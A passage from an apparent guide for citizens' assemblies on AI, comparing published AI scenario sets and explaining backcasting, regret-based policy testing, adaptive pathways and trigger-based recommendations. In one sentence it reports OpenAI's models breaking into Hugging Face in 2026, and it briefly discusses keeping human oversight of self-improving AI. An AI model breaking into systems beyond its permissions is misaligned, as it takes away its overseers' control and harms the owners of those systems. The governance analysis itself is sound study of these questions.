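| OECD, 2026 | Four scenarios from expert views and measures of AI capability | 2030 | Policymakers |

AI 2027 and Europe 2031 would be poor choices for an assembly's main set of scenarios, because each follows essentially one path. Landemore objects that neither asks what ordinary people want from AI. AI 2027 treats them as a population to protect, and Europe 2031 treats them at best as an audience to mobilise. More than half the months AI 2027 covers have also passed, and an assembly that met in spring 2027 would report shortly before the story ends. Both would work better as evidence, with one of the authors as a witness for members to question.

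The Centre's set covers a wide range, but its content dates from April 2025. In its Diplomacy scenarios, a major AI incident in 2027 or 2028 sharply slows the growth of training. Assembly members have already seen OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face in 2026, and would want to know whether that counts as a major incident.

The British scenarios from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. In the slowest, AI Disappoints, an "AI bust" in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis, and AI systems still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030. Neither fits what has happened. The 2026 report replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, in which progress slows but AI still writes nearly all code by 2030.

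The new set is also becoming outdated. In both of its slow scenarios, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". Three months after the report came out, OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem that its AI had produced. Both scenarios need revising on that point, although progress could still slow in fields that have no automatic way to check answers.

Even so, the 2026 British set is the best starting point for an assembly. Every scenario covers the same six subjects in the same order, and the team added Augmented Growth, with an economic boom and mostly secure AI, to balance risks with opportunities. The scenarios need rewriting in plain language, with people in them, and other countries would have to replace much of the economics. The OECD's set is narrower. It describes how far AI progresses, as a baseline for studying the effects, and could help a content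 group define slow and fast gains. Any version in which progress stalled early in 2026 is already out of date, but a later stall is still possible.

Agreement between these sets of scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on several of them. Juijn co-wrote both Europe 2031 and the Centre's scenarios. The Centre's reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as well as Hobbs and Docherty, and Hobbs also advised the British team in 2026. If all the sets leave out a possible future, their authors may share a blind spot.

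### Members of the public who have worked with scenarios

The largest exercise so far is the Global AI Dialogues. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) describes one-day workshops with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. Some participants discussed generative AI, which produces text and images, and others discussed facial processing, which includes recognising people on camera.

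Participants received reading material a week or two beforehand and tried out the technology on the day. In groups, mostly of four to seven people, they picked a "what if" question, such as what would happen if the police adopted facial processing. They mapped the direct and indirect consequences, voted on which mattered most, and judged how likely and how serious these were. Then they worked out who could influence the result, described a future they wanted, and listed measures to reach it.

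At least 96% of those who discussed generative AI said it could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. Between 75% and 100% of those who discussed facial processing said the same about that technology, with Indians and Germans more critical than Bolivians, Nigerians and Japanese. More than nine in ten in both groups wanted legally binding rules. Participants saw generative AI mainly as a way to make knowledge and public services easier to access. Many expected facial processing to improve safety and convenience, even after listing risks such as misuse, inaccurate results and the loss of privacy.

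The dialogues show that people with no special knowledge can get from a "what if" question to proposed measures within a day. They are weaker evidence of what a whole population would conclude, because participants volunteered and the organisers then chose among them for a mix of gender, age and knowledge of AI. The 96% is also hard to interpret, because almost anything could be part of a desirable future if it met the right requirements. Each group explored a single assumption about technology that already existed, so nobody had to find a measure that would work in several futures.

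In a much smaller British exercise, a research company brought together 32 people in three places to discuss all five scenarios of 2023, and each person attended two workshops. They put safety above everything else and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. Their favourite future was AI Disappoints, of which one participant said, "This is more 'society is still here, and jobs are still here'".

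The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the scenarios probably influenced that result. The team had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, so participants were choosing between several troubled futures and a disappointing one. Facilitators explained this at the start and repeated it, but that doesn't seem to have been enough. The scenarios can't fully explain the result, since participants had expressed more concern than excitement before seeing them. The future they liked best was also the first to become outdated, so an assembly that had based its recommendations on it would now have to start again.

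### How scenarios mislead, and what to do about it

Each added detail makes a story more vivid and easier to believe, but less probable, because one more thing has to come true. If a story depends on ten events, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the power 10, or about 11%.

Europe 2031 is a detailed scenario of 18,000 words. Near its end, the American vice-president phones three European leaders and demands control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, in return for access to computing power. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that the story went viral and was widely discussed in Brussels tech circles. The story came out one day before the American government decided to block Anthropic's Fable model, according to ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained*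 (2026). A coincidence like that can make the whole story feel confirmed, but it is weak evidence of what will happen to ASML.

Stories also narrow the choices. Frederike, a critic who shares the story's sense of urgency, notes in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that the story leaves Europe with three bad options: becoming an American protectorate, turning to China or fading into irrelevance. The best protection against both problems is to make every future equally vivid. If one future has a film, all of them need one, and the gains need as much concrete detail as the harms. For each future, members can also write down two events that would prevent it.

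People tend to treat the middle scenario as the forecast. In the 2026 British set, AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and "continues" can sound like the official view. Combining two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, gives four scenarios with no middle one. Organisers who prefer an odd number of scenarios can at least present them to each table in a different order and avoid names like "baseline".

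Neither the British team nor the Centre assigned probabilities to its scenarios. This is sensible when experts can't agree on them, but members may infer from four descriptions of equal length that each scenario has a 25% chance. The chair should tell them that this isn't so and refer them to the forecasters' ranges from the briefing.

The scenarios that organisers choose can determine what an assembly recommends. Britain's health department adapted the 2026 set for its own planning and kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI, reasoning that it needed to decide how to use advanced AI rather than whether it would exist. A citizens' assembly working from those three could easily recommend cutting training places that the country would need if progress slowed.

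Lee avoided some of this in a second workshop by using four ready-made patterns that fit any subject: growth, collapse, continuation and transformation. However, a member who reads the word "collapse" is already inclined to see that future as bad. The content group would do better to publish every combination it discarded, with its reasons, and leave one scenario for members to choose or write themselves. The commissioning body can correct factual mistakes but shouldn't have a veto.

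Finally, the scenarios can go out of date between sessions. The Centre for Future Generations warns that one or two months of AI development can substantially change its projected paths, and an average assembly lasts about four months. Scenarios stay current longer if they describe what AI can do and what happens to people, and don't name models. Somebody outside the writing team should check the scenarios before each assembly weekend and give members a dated page of changes.

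Organisers have reason to rewrite a future when an event makes it impossible, or when an event changes the starting point of every future, such as a new law or a war that cuts off the supply of chips. An event that only makes a future less likely isn't a reason to drop it. If organisers removed the futures in which AI develops slowly after every impressive result and restored them after every disappointment, the news would steer members' deliberations. When a future changes, the tables that relied on it should reread their draft recommendations before writing new ones.

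## Backcasting from a future the members want

In backcasting, members describe a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They do this after working through several exploratory scenarios, when they know what they might have to cope with but nobody has yet asked them what they would like to happen. If they started drafting without backcasting first, they would probably produce a list of defences.

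### Why energy researchers began at the end

In the 1970s, energy planners usually extended past growth in demand into the future and concluded that their countries needed many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear power stations. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, objected that future demand depended mainly on the policies governments were choosing. He proposed describing a desirable energy system first and then looking for policies that would lead to it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982).

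One problem with forecasts is that people act on them. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* gives the example of officials who expect 50% more road traffic in ten years and build roads to carry it, which helps the forecast come true. Officials who set out to cut traffic by 20% would spend the money differently. Something similar could happen with AI. If a government hears that AI will do nearly all office work by 2035 and closes its accounting courses, hospitals will struggle to hire accountants and will buy AI systems instead. Wilson's *Integrated Backcasting* (2006) describes backcasting as resolving today's problems in the future through choice, without letting dominant trends limit the solutions.

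The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that backcasting suits complex, persistent problems that need a major change, especially when current trends are part of the problem and there is enough time to develop radically different options. Advanced AI fits that description well, though there may not be enough time. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, add that backcasting is unnecessary when ordinary planning would reach the goal, as it would if an assembly wanted every school to have a chatbot.

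In early backcasts, experts chose the goal, modelled the economy that would meet it and gave the results to officials. In the early 1990s, Dutch researchers began to involve companies, campaigners and citizens. Robinson later argued for including non-experts. In one project in western Canada, residents used a computer model to build futures for their own river basin, looked at the results, and changed their choices if they disliked what they saw. Assembly members need the same chance to see the consequences of the future they want before they commit to it.

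### Five steps for an assembly

Backcasting should come after the exploratory scenarios. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises people to identify the range of possible futures first, because otherwise the future they want tends to be the present with a few improvements. The steps below adapt the usual research method to an assembly.

1. Agree an end state, which is the desired future from which the backcast starts. Members should describe it through people's lives, as in the sketches of Maria's hospital. "AI that benefits everyone" is too vague, because two members who want opposite things could both vote for it.
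2. State what must be true in that future. If patients can always see a human doctor, for example, somebody must still be training doctors.
3. Work back through milestones. Researchers have given surprisingly little guidance on this step, so facilitators need a simple question to repeat: what would have to be in place a few years earlier for this to be possible?
4. Find the obstacles at each milestone, including the people who would lose out.
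5. Name the first actions and who takes them. Quist's version of the method has participants work out what has to change, how, and who has to do it.

Some steps are possible only at certain times. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, lists finding these "windows of opportunity" as one purpose of a backcast. If a hospital signs a ten-year contract for an AI system in 2029 without the right to take its records elsewhere, its next good chance to demand that right is in 2039.

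### From 2040 back to next year

Suppose a national assembly reports at the end of 2026, and its members agree on this end state:

> In 2040, AI does most office work. Anyone who loses a job keeps 80% of their pay for up to two years while they retrain or look for another job.

They then ask what must be true for that future to happen. The scheme has to cover everyone who loses a job, because it would often be impossible to prove that AI was the cause. The money can't come mainly from a tax on wages, because wages would shrink just as claims rose. And the scheme needs enough savings to get through a bad year.

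A visiting economist helps them estimate the cost. The country has 10 million office workers, who earn €30,000 a year on average. If 5% of them lose their jobs in one year, 500,000 people each receive €24,000 a year, which comes to €12 billion. If none of them finds work within two years, the total is €24 billion. A levy on company profits that raises €4 billion a year would take six years to raise that much.

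The members fill in the table from the top, starting in 2040.

| Year | What has to be in place | Main obstacle | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | The scheme pays everyone who qualifies, even in a bad year | Claims exceed savings | The fund's trustees |
| 2037 | The fund holds €24 billion | A finance minister spends it on something else | Parliament, by making the trustees independent |
| 2031 | The levy starts, and the payment system is ready | Companies move their profits abroad | The tax authority |
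| 2029 | Parliament passes the law | Employers and unions disagree about the levy | The labour minister and parliament |
| 2028 | Two regions try the scheme for a year | Too few people lose jobs there to learn much | The labour ministry |
| 2027 | The ministry publishes the costs and chooses the two regions | It has no staff for the work | The labour minister |

While looking for obstacles, a member points out that the scheme would pay nothing to graduates who never get a first job, because they haven't lost one. The members could return to the end state and add these graduates, which would make the scheme cost more, or state explicitly that it leaves them out. Going back like this is normal, and members often learn most from doing it.

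The first recommendation, taken from the bottom row, is that the labour minister should publish the costs and name two regions by the end of 2027. This is a small request compared with the ambitious future the members want, but it is specific enough for anyone to check whether the minister has done it.

### If highly capable AI arrives in 2028

Suppose AI that can do most office work goes on sale in the summer of 2028. Companies take about a year to reorganise around it, and large job losses begin in the summer of 2029. By then the trial has just ended or is about to, parliament is still debating the law, and the fund is empty because the levy doesn't start until 2031. Every milestone that would put money in people's accounts comes too late. This scenario is plausible, since Shane Legg sees at least an even chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028.

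Backcasting developed in fields that change more slowly than AI. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed it for changes over 20 to 100 years, and Kishita and colleagues class 10 to 20 years as "short-term". Planning by calendar date works reasonably well for replacing power stations, which last for decades, but badly when experts disagree by ten years or more about when the main event will happen.

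*Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group in the CEPS exercise ran into this "timeline problem" when it discussed a future of rapid automation. Some thought governments could redistribute income quickly if they had the will, as in the New Deal. Others doubted that democracies working to an electoral timetable could keep up. The group's proposals also varied in difficulty. Tax incentives for companies to retrain staff were fairly easy and quick. Sharing out the gains from higher productivity was a hard, long-term goal, but if automation came fast, the country would need the slowest policies first.

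One possible way to repair the plan is to date its steps from a capability event instead of a calendar year, though this is not an established technique. In the example, the event could be an AI system on public sale completing 80% of a fixed set of week-long office tasks as well as the staff who normally do them.

Dating every step from the event would be another mistake, because some steps take too long. Let *L* be the time a step takes, and *G* the time between the event and the harm the step is meant to prevent. If *L* is greater than *G*, a government that waits for the event will finish too late, by *L* − *G*. Since nobody knows when the event will come, the government has to begin such a step now. In the example, *G* is 12 months, so this applies to any step that takes more than a year.

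| Step | Time needed | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a standby law | 18 months | Now |
| Build the payment system | 24 months | Now |
| Borrow the first €12 billion | 3 months | At the event |
| Set up the levy that repays the loan | 9 months | At the event |

If the government starts in January 2027, the law is ready in mid-2028 and the payment system in January 2029, about six months before the large job losses begin. The end state also no longer has a date, and instead describes life some years after AI can first do most office work.

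The repaired plan has its own drawbacks. Parliament would have to debate the law while the two regions were still trying the scheme, so it would have less evidence. If AI developed slowly, the country would have borrowed money that it could have saved, and it would maintain a payment system for years without needing it. Members might compromise by starting a small levy now.

The estimate of *G* is also a guess. If companies cut jobs within three months of the event, even the levy would have to be ready beforehand. Members could work through the plan with gaps of 3, 12 and 36 months and see which steps' start dates change. A step that has to start now in all three cases is a good candidate for the final report.

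The event may not happen all at once, either. AI could do a bookkeeper's work long before it could do a lawyer's, so the members might need several events, each for a different kind of work. Somebody also has to decide when an event has happened, and a company that would pay the levy has a reason to say it hasn't. The triggers in the next section have the same problem.

### Three expert exercises on AI

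Experts have tried backcasting on AI at least three times, but the results resemble the tables above less than an assembly's organisers might hope.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with the organisers. The participants split into two groups, and each group received a different account of a flourishing world in 2045.

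In Rising Choir, an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people so that they can decide everything from drinking fountains to treaties. There are two humanoid robots per person, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. In The Singularis, people enhanced with AI live in harmony with people who aren't, and everybody works ten hours a week. The organisers asked each group to imagine it had written a best-seller in 2045 about how AI had unexpectedly made such a future possible. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed the "authors".

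The interview is worth copying because it is hard to stay vague when a journalist asks what happened next. The scenarios caused more trouble. The Rising Choir group spent much of its morning disputing its assigned future, asking, for example, whether a tool that collects everyone's opinions would value expertise. The other group found a path to its future, in which patients demand AI implants for chronic illnesses, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually become enhancements. But its members doubted that people would be happy with a ten-hour work week, since some get satisfaction and status from work.

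Over lunch, the organisers presented three historical cases, covering machines that replaced workers, the booms and busts that accompanied technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The discussions broadened in the afternoon, when participants asked whether institutions built in the last century would suit this one and worried that governments had too little expertise to regulate AI. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, because it showed participants how different the past was and made a very different future easier to believe in.

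That is plausible, but the participants had also spent the morning raising their objections, and might have moved on after lunch even without the historical cases. The organisers didn't formally evaluate the effect. They suggest comparing workshops with and without the cases, which a large assembly could do by giving them to half its tables first. The workshop's conclusions were also rather general, such as the need for more flexible regulation and more international cooperation, and included no tasks or deadlines for particular offices.

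The organisers advise letting participants write the scenarios, even if that means adding a second day. They also recommend including everyday citizens, and mention a citizens' assembly as a possible later step.

A panel of AI experts in Hungary wrote its own vision of the future over two separate days in the summer of 2022. Its members came from business, universities and civil society, but all except one were men. On the first day they wrote short headlines from an ideal future. Researchers combined these into a single text, which the panel corrected before the second day. Small groups then set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked out steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025.

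The panel wanted AI to serve individual well-being above all, within the limits of what the planet can sustain. Its members expected AI to become fully capable of developing itself, but they assumed that people would still oversee its direction. Many safety researchers would call maintaining that oversight the hardest part of the problem. A backcast should treat continued human control as something the plan has to achieve, with its own milestones and obstacles.

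The dates are another weakness. The plan has no step between 2025 and 2040, so a system that arrived in 2028 would fall in the gap. The panel met a few months before ChatGPT came out, when this mistake was easier to make than it would be now.

The CEPS exercise, which brought together 21 experts for two days in 2025, was useful, but it was closer to testing policies against exploratory scenarios than to backcasting from a future people want. It used the two futures for 2045 described in the last section, one with fast automation and one with slower, government-led progress. The experts helped to develop these futures, but Aires Gomes and colleagues write that they "were not working with a desired future". Each group had to find policies that would strengthen Europe's AI industry and protect its workers within a future that its members might dislike, and the groups found this difficult.

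The group with the fast future first had to work out whether its world made sense, including who would make a profit and why anybody would invest if AI drove the cost of production towards zero. They kept coming back to a universal basic income, but never settled who would pay for it or whom people would trust to run it. An assembly is likely to get stuck on the same questions. It would help to have an economist present while members write the end state, to answer questions about whether its parts are consistent without saying which future is best.

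### Citizens who have used backcasting

None of these three exercises used citizens chosen by lottery. The closest exercise on AI is probably the Global AI Dialogues, whose volunteers ended their day by listing measures to reach a future they wanted.

Citizens have more experience with backcasting on other subjects, although Quist notes that it has mainly involved professionals. Kishita and colleagues list projects in which citizens helped to develop visions or backcasts for local climate policy in Sweden, energy in Canada and neighbourhoods in Europe. In workshops in one Japanese municipality, citizens imagined a city that had cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 75% by 2050 and worked out paths to it. Researchers did the calculations and later asked local households for their views on the results. Like the dialogues, these projects are better evidence that ordinary people can do this work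 than of what a whole population would want.

A good vision can also fail to produce any change. Kishita and colleagues include two Dutch projects in their comparison, one on sustainable lifestyles and the other on food. They find no clear impact in the Netherlands from the first and only limited implementation of the second, even though government officials took part in both. Two projects are a small sample, but they are a good reason to insist on the last column of the table, which names who acts.

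The expert exercises also suggest how long an assembly needs for a backcast. The Hungarian and CEPS groups each took two days, and RAND's organisers thought one day was too short for participants to write their own scenarios. Assembly members new to the subject are unlikely to be faster. Two days is a lot of an average assembly's nine, but members can put most of what they write during the backcast straight into their draft recommendations.

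### Ready-made futures

Organisers who are short of time may want to start from a desirable future that somebody else has written. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, offers two in a project called AI Pathways. In the Tool AI pathway, people use powerful systems that have little ability to act on their own, and still get many of the benefits they expect from human-level AI. In the d/acc pathway (short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technology from the bottom up, with an emphasis on defences. Both include timelines and trade-offs. The two writers, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, interviewed experts and revised the texts after several rounds of comments. The institute also put questions about the main milestones on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

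Those forecasting questions could be very useful to an assembly, because members could see which parts of a desirable future outsiders consider unlikely. The futures themselves are a riskier starting point. Several of the people interviewed for the d/acc pathway run or fund projects of the kind it favours. Rising Choir, one of RAND's two scenarios, came from a competition run by the same programme at the Foresight Institute, so using it alongside AI Pathways would add less variety than it seems to.

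It is also somewhat unclear what the experts were endorsing. According to the Tool AI report, nearly all of them preferred that kind of future, "at least for the near term". This surprised a reader who had run a survey on the same forum, in which only one of 39 people wanted to ban AI agents. A project member replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave the option of building more general systems later, when society was better prepared. They might have reacted very differently to a permanent arrangement.

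Assembly members should say whether they want their end state to be permanent or a pause for further thought, because the two can require different first steps. A society that may want more capable AI later should keep the research teams that could build it safely, while one that wants a permanent limit on AI capability might prefer to close them.

The best time to hand out ready-made futures is after members have written their own, when they can borrow ideas they had missed. If they read a polished version first, they may spend the morning arguing with it, as RAND's group did, or adopt it.

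### Speaking for people in the future

Many of the people who will live with the results of an assembly's advice are children or haven't been born. In Future Design, an approach used in Japan, some participants speak as people living decades from now and negotiate with others who speak for the present. Kishita and colleagues list role-play among the methods researchers have combined with backcasting.

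In 2026 the European Commission's in-house policy lab tried a version with AI at a workshop in Brussels (EU Policy Lab, *Many futures, many voices*, 2026). Participants searched four backpacks supposedly left behind by young Europeans from 2040 and tried to work out who the owners were. They then questioned the owners, whom AI systems played. The organisers had based the characters and objects on early signs of real change. They found that participants wanted to know this, because they didn't want to discuss arbitrary inventions.

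The objects, such as an "emotional sync patch" and a visor that limits what the wearer senses, led to the richest conversations. The AI characters were engaging, but their answers were sometimes so specific that they left little for people to imagine together. Some conversations began to feel like interrogations. Participants also struggled to design policies for people whose values they didn't know.

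That difficulty applies to any role-play, because a member who speaks for somebody in 2040 has to invent that person's opinions and will usually fall back on the member's own. An AI character adds the views built into the model and those of whoever wrote its instructions, which is a poor idea in an assembly that may recommend how to regulate the model's developer. It would be better for members to play the parts themselves and use them to find faults in a plan. In the worked example, one member could play a 30-year-old in 2040 who is still paying for the levy through higher prices, and another could play a graduate whom the scheme left out. Members can see what these people would complain about without knowing everything they believe.

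If the shorter AI timelines are right, the future people members speak for could be themselves in five years' time rather than their descendants, which should make the exercise easier and perhaps more uncomfortable.

### Rival wishes, hidden losers and surprises

A hundred members won't all want the same future. Suppose 40 want AI to do most of the work while everyone lives on a share of the profits, 35 want people to keep their jobs and use AI as a tool, and 25 don't want anyone to build AI more capable than people. A skilled facilitator could get them all to sign "AI in the service of humanity", but that statement is too vague to work back from.

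Each group should instead backcast from its own end state, and the assembly can then compare the first actions. Lempert and colleagues argue that even people who disagree about utopia can use the process to find near-term policies compatible with many visions. All three groups might want the income scheme and a public body that can test what AI systems can do. They would probably split over whether the government should ever license a system that outperforms experts at everything, and the assembly should report that split.

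Some steps, such as an annual report, fit every plan only because they do very little, so overlap alone isn't enough to rank a step highly. It helps to ask each group what would happen to its plan without the shared step. If little would change, the step belongs near the bottom of the list.

An attractive end state can also hide who loses. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis studied utopias written since the Renaissance and concluded that he would refuse to live in any of them, mainly because they left so little room for personal freedom or dissent. Marius de Geus, also Dutch, replied that utopias can still serve as a compass, as long as nobody treats them as a building plan. The CEPS experts met a smaller version of this problem when some proposed paying people a basic income in return for taking part in local councils or community projects, and others worried that this would turn into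 a system for scoring citizens' behaviour.

Members can expose such conflicts by writing half a page about a day in the life of someone who is worse off in their end state. For the income scheme, it might be a self-employed designer who loses all her clients to AI but receives nothing because she has no employer. If the members can't think of anyone, they should ask the table that likes their future least.

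The last objection is that something unexpected will ruin the plan. It probably will, and RAND's organisers allowed for this by asking participants which surprises had helped or hindered them on the way to 2045. In an assembly, each table could pass its plan to another table, which adds one unwelcome event, such as the collapse of the company that supplies most of the country's AI systems. The first table then marks which steps would still be worth taking. Publishing the costs of an income scheme in 2027 would still be worthwhile after almost any such event, but the company's collapse would ruin a fund that had put its €24 billion into the company's shares.

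Robinson wanted a backcast to show how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, not to serve as a blueprint. The members' report should therefore include their reasons for choosing the end state as well as the steps towards it. If events rule out the scheme they designed, a minister who knows they wanted people to keep their homes if they lose their jobs can look for another way to achieve that.

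## Testing proposals against many futures and setting triggers

The backcast gives members a plan for reaching a future they want. The exploratory scenarios describe other futures they might get, and a plan that suits slow progress in AI could be useless if progress is fast. Members therefore need to test each proposal against every scenario, revise the ones that fail, and decide what can wait until they know more.

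Two methods from research on deep uncertainty help with testing proposals and setting triggers. Robust decision making is a search for policies that do acceptably well in many futures. Adaptive pathways are plans that set out in advance when to switch from one policy to another.

### Robust decision making

A conventional analysis asks everyone to agree on a forecast and then finds the best policy for it. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts from the policies people are proposing and asks in which futures each would fail. It usually has five steps:

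1. Agree on what people want to achieve, which policies they could use, what they are uncertain about, and how all these affect one another.
2. Work out how each policy would do in a large number of futures, usually with a computer model.
3. Look for what the failures have in common. A licensing scheme might fail mostly in futures where anyone can download the best AI systems.
4. Compare what people would give up by choosing one policy over another.
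5. Change the policies to fix their weak points, then test them again.

One early study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power and how quickly news of a good technology spreads between firms. Researchers tested the policies in 1,611 futures. All of these matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining the tax and subsidy was robust under two different definitions, and the researchers reached this result without having to judge which futures were likely.

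An assembly can do a rough version of this by hand. Five proposals and four scenarios make 20 pairs, which 12 tables can cover in two rounds. For each pair, the table writes down what would go wrong and which assumptions the proposal depends on. RAND's planners call an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan would fail without it. One load-bearing assumption of a licensing scheme is that inspectors can tell what an AI system can do.

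### Three policies in three futures

Suppose members have narrowed their proposals to three, and give each a score out of 100 in three futures. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Rapid progress | Gradual progress | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| Licensing now | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Inspection powers now, licensing later | 65 | 70 | 75 |

In a real assembly, members would decide what matters and how much, and experts would estimate how each policy would do on each criterion. Members might give half the weight to preventing serious harm, 30% to people's access to useful systems and 20% to cost. If experts rate the third policy under rapid progress at 70 for preventing harm, 60 for access and 60 for cost, its score is 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 65. Experts will disagree about the ratings, and members about the weights, so organisers should keep the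 rival versions of the table.

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there:

regret(a, s) = max score(b, s) − score(a, s), where *b* runs over every policy on the list

Under stalled progress, for example, the best policy scores 90 and licensing now scores 40, so its regret is 50.

| Policy | Rapid | Gradual | Stalled | Largest regret |
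|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Licensing now | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Inspection powers now, licensing later | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

One common rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the third. It isn't the best under either rapid or stalled progress, but it is always close to the best.

The third policy also does well for members who prefer to think in probabilities. Set the gradual future aside for a moment, and let *p* be the chance of rapid progress. The average scores are then:

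- no licensing: 10*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 − 80*p*
- licensing now: 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 40*p*
- inspection powers now, licensing later: 65*p* + 75(1 − *p*) = 75 − 10*p*

The third policy beats no licensing when *p* is above 15/70, or about 21%, and beats licensing now when *p* is below 35/50, or 70%. A member who puts the chance of rapid progress at 30% and another who puts it at 65% can therefore vote for the same policy without settling who is right.

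Adding the gradual future back can only help the third policy, because in that future it ties with no licensing and beats licensing now by ten points. Suppose a member gives rapid progress a 15% chance, roughly what Ege Erdil gives to a feedback loop in AI research. If the member gives the other 85% to stalled progress, 15% is too low to favor the third policy. But if the member gives gradual progress 50% and stalled progress 35%, the third policy averages 71, no licensing 68 and licensing now 56. A member who is 80% sure of rapid progress should still prefer licensing now, and the assembly's report should record that disagreement.

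Members can also check how large an error in the scores would change the result. Licensing now would have the smaller maximum regret only if the third policy's score under rapid progress fell from 65 to below 30. The range of probabilities is more sensitive to errors, and would shrink from 21–70% to 25–58% if that score were 55 instead of 65.

Using regret has two problems. The first is that it treats 15 points lost under rapid progress as no worse than 15 points lost under stalled progress. Someone who fears that an unlicensed system could kill millions of people has good reason to reject that. Members can deal with this by agreeing on a floor, the lowest score they would accept in any future. With a floor of 50, "no licensing" fails because of its 10 and "licensing now" fails because of its 40.

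The other problem is that adding a policy to the list can change the order of the policies already there. Here is a different invented example:

| Policy | Rapid | Stalled | Largest regret, first two policies only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests | 50 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Compulsory tests | 70 | 65 | 15 | 30 |
| Tax cut for AI companies | 20 | 95 | – | 50 |

Adding the tax cut changes the winner from compulsory tests to voluntary tests. The tax cut has the largest regret of the three, so this rule would never choose it. But it raises the best score under stalled progress from 80 to 95, and regret is measured against the best score. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an option that has no chance of winning.

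In the licensing example, no fourth policy could change the order of the first three, because the gaps are wide and no score can exceed 100. When scores are closer, organisers should close the list of policies before anyone fills in the table, then remove each policy in turn to see whether the order of the others changes. A floor avoids the problem because each policy passes or fails on its own.

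### Adaptive pathways and the Dutch delta

The third policy scores well mostly because it postpones an expensive decision. Postponing is only sensible if somebody knows what they are waiting for and can act in time, and adaptive pathways is a way of planning for that:

1. Work out under what conditions the present policy would stop being good enough.
2. List the policies that could replace it, and how long each takes to prepare.
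3. Draw the possible sequences, like lines on a metro map, and mark any step that would close off a later one.
4. Start now on whatever is needed in every sequence, and on whatever keeps the later choices open.
5. Watch the signposts, and switch when one reaches its trigger.

The Netherlands plans its flood defences and fresh water in much this way. By the end of this century, the sea could be 0.28 to 1.88 metres above its 1995 level. The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* explains that it is usually unwise to fix every detail for the next 50 to 100 years. But waiting for certainty would be dangerous, because the Delta Works took decades to build. The programme therefore keeps several strategies ready and favours measures that engineers can adjust, such as adding more or less sand to the coast. Before replacing a worn-out lock, planners also check whether the site will need a pump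 ten years later, so that they don't pay for the work twice.

At each review, the Delta Programme sorts its decisions into those needed now, those that can wait for the next review, and those that can wait longer. An assembly could sort its draft recommendations the same way in an afternoon.

A Signal Group of experts has monitored changing conditions for the Delta Programme since 2017, using eight indicators and reporting every year. Its members come from bodies such as the meteorological institute and the national statistics office. They also watch political and social preferences, since a plan can fail because people want something different. The government can adjust its strategies annually and reviews them thoroughly every six years. The second of these reviews began in mid-2023 and is the basis for the 2027 programme, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional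 Measures and Decisions*, published by the regional water authority HHNK.

The group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating, and in 2019 the responsible minister started a research programme lasting several years. This shows that a warning can get a response from a minister. It is weaker evidence that a warning would lead to expensive or unpopular measures, because research is fairly easy to agree to.

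Sea level changes slowly enough for yearly reports, while some measures of AI have recently been doubling every few months. A company facing a licensing law might also gain a good deal from a low measurement of its system's abilities, whereas nobody makes money from a low tide gauge reading.

### Writing a conditional recommendation

"Inspection powers now, licensing later" is too vague for a minister to carry out. Somebody has to say when "later" is. The assembly can do so with a conditional recommendation, which has the form "if this happens, do that". A usable one has five parts:

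| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Signpost | The longest practice cyberattack that any AI system, released or not, can complete by itself half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human team would need |
| Trigger | 8 hours |
| Action | Bring the licensing law into force within 12 months |
| Responsible body | The technology minister, acting on the AI inspectorate's published reading |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2030, unless parliament renews it |

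The first recommendation, to create the inspectorate and pass the licensing law in standby form, has no condition because without it nobody would take the readings and there would be no law to bring into force.

The expiry date matters because a measure that is sensible in 2027 may mean little by 2031. It also means parliament must reconsider the recommendation if progress stalls and the trigger is never reached. Members should avoid a date so early that a government could wait for the recommendation to lapse.

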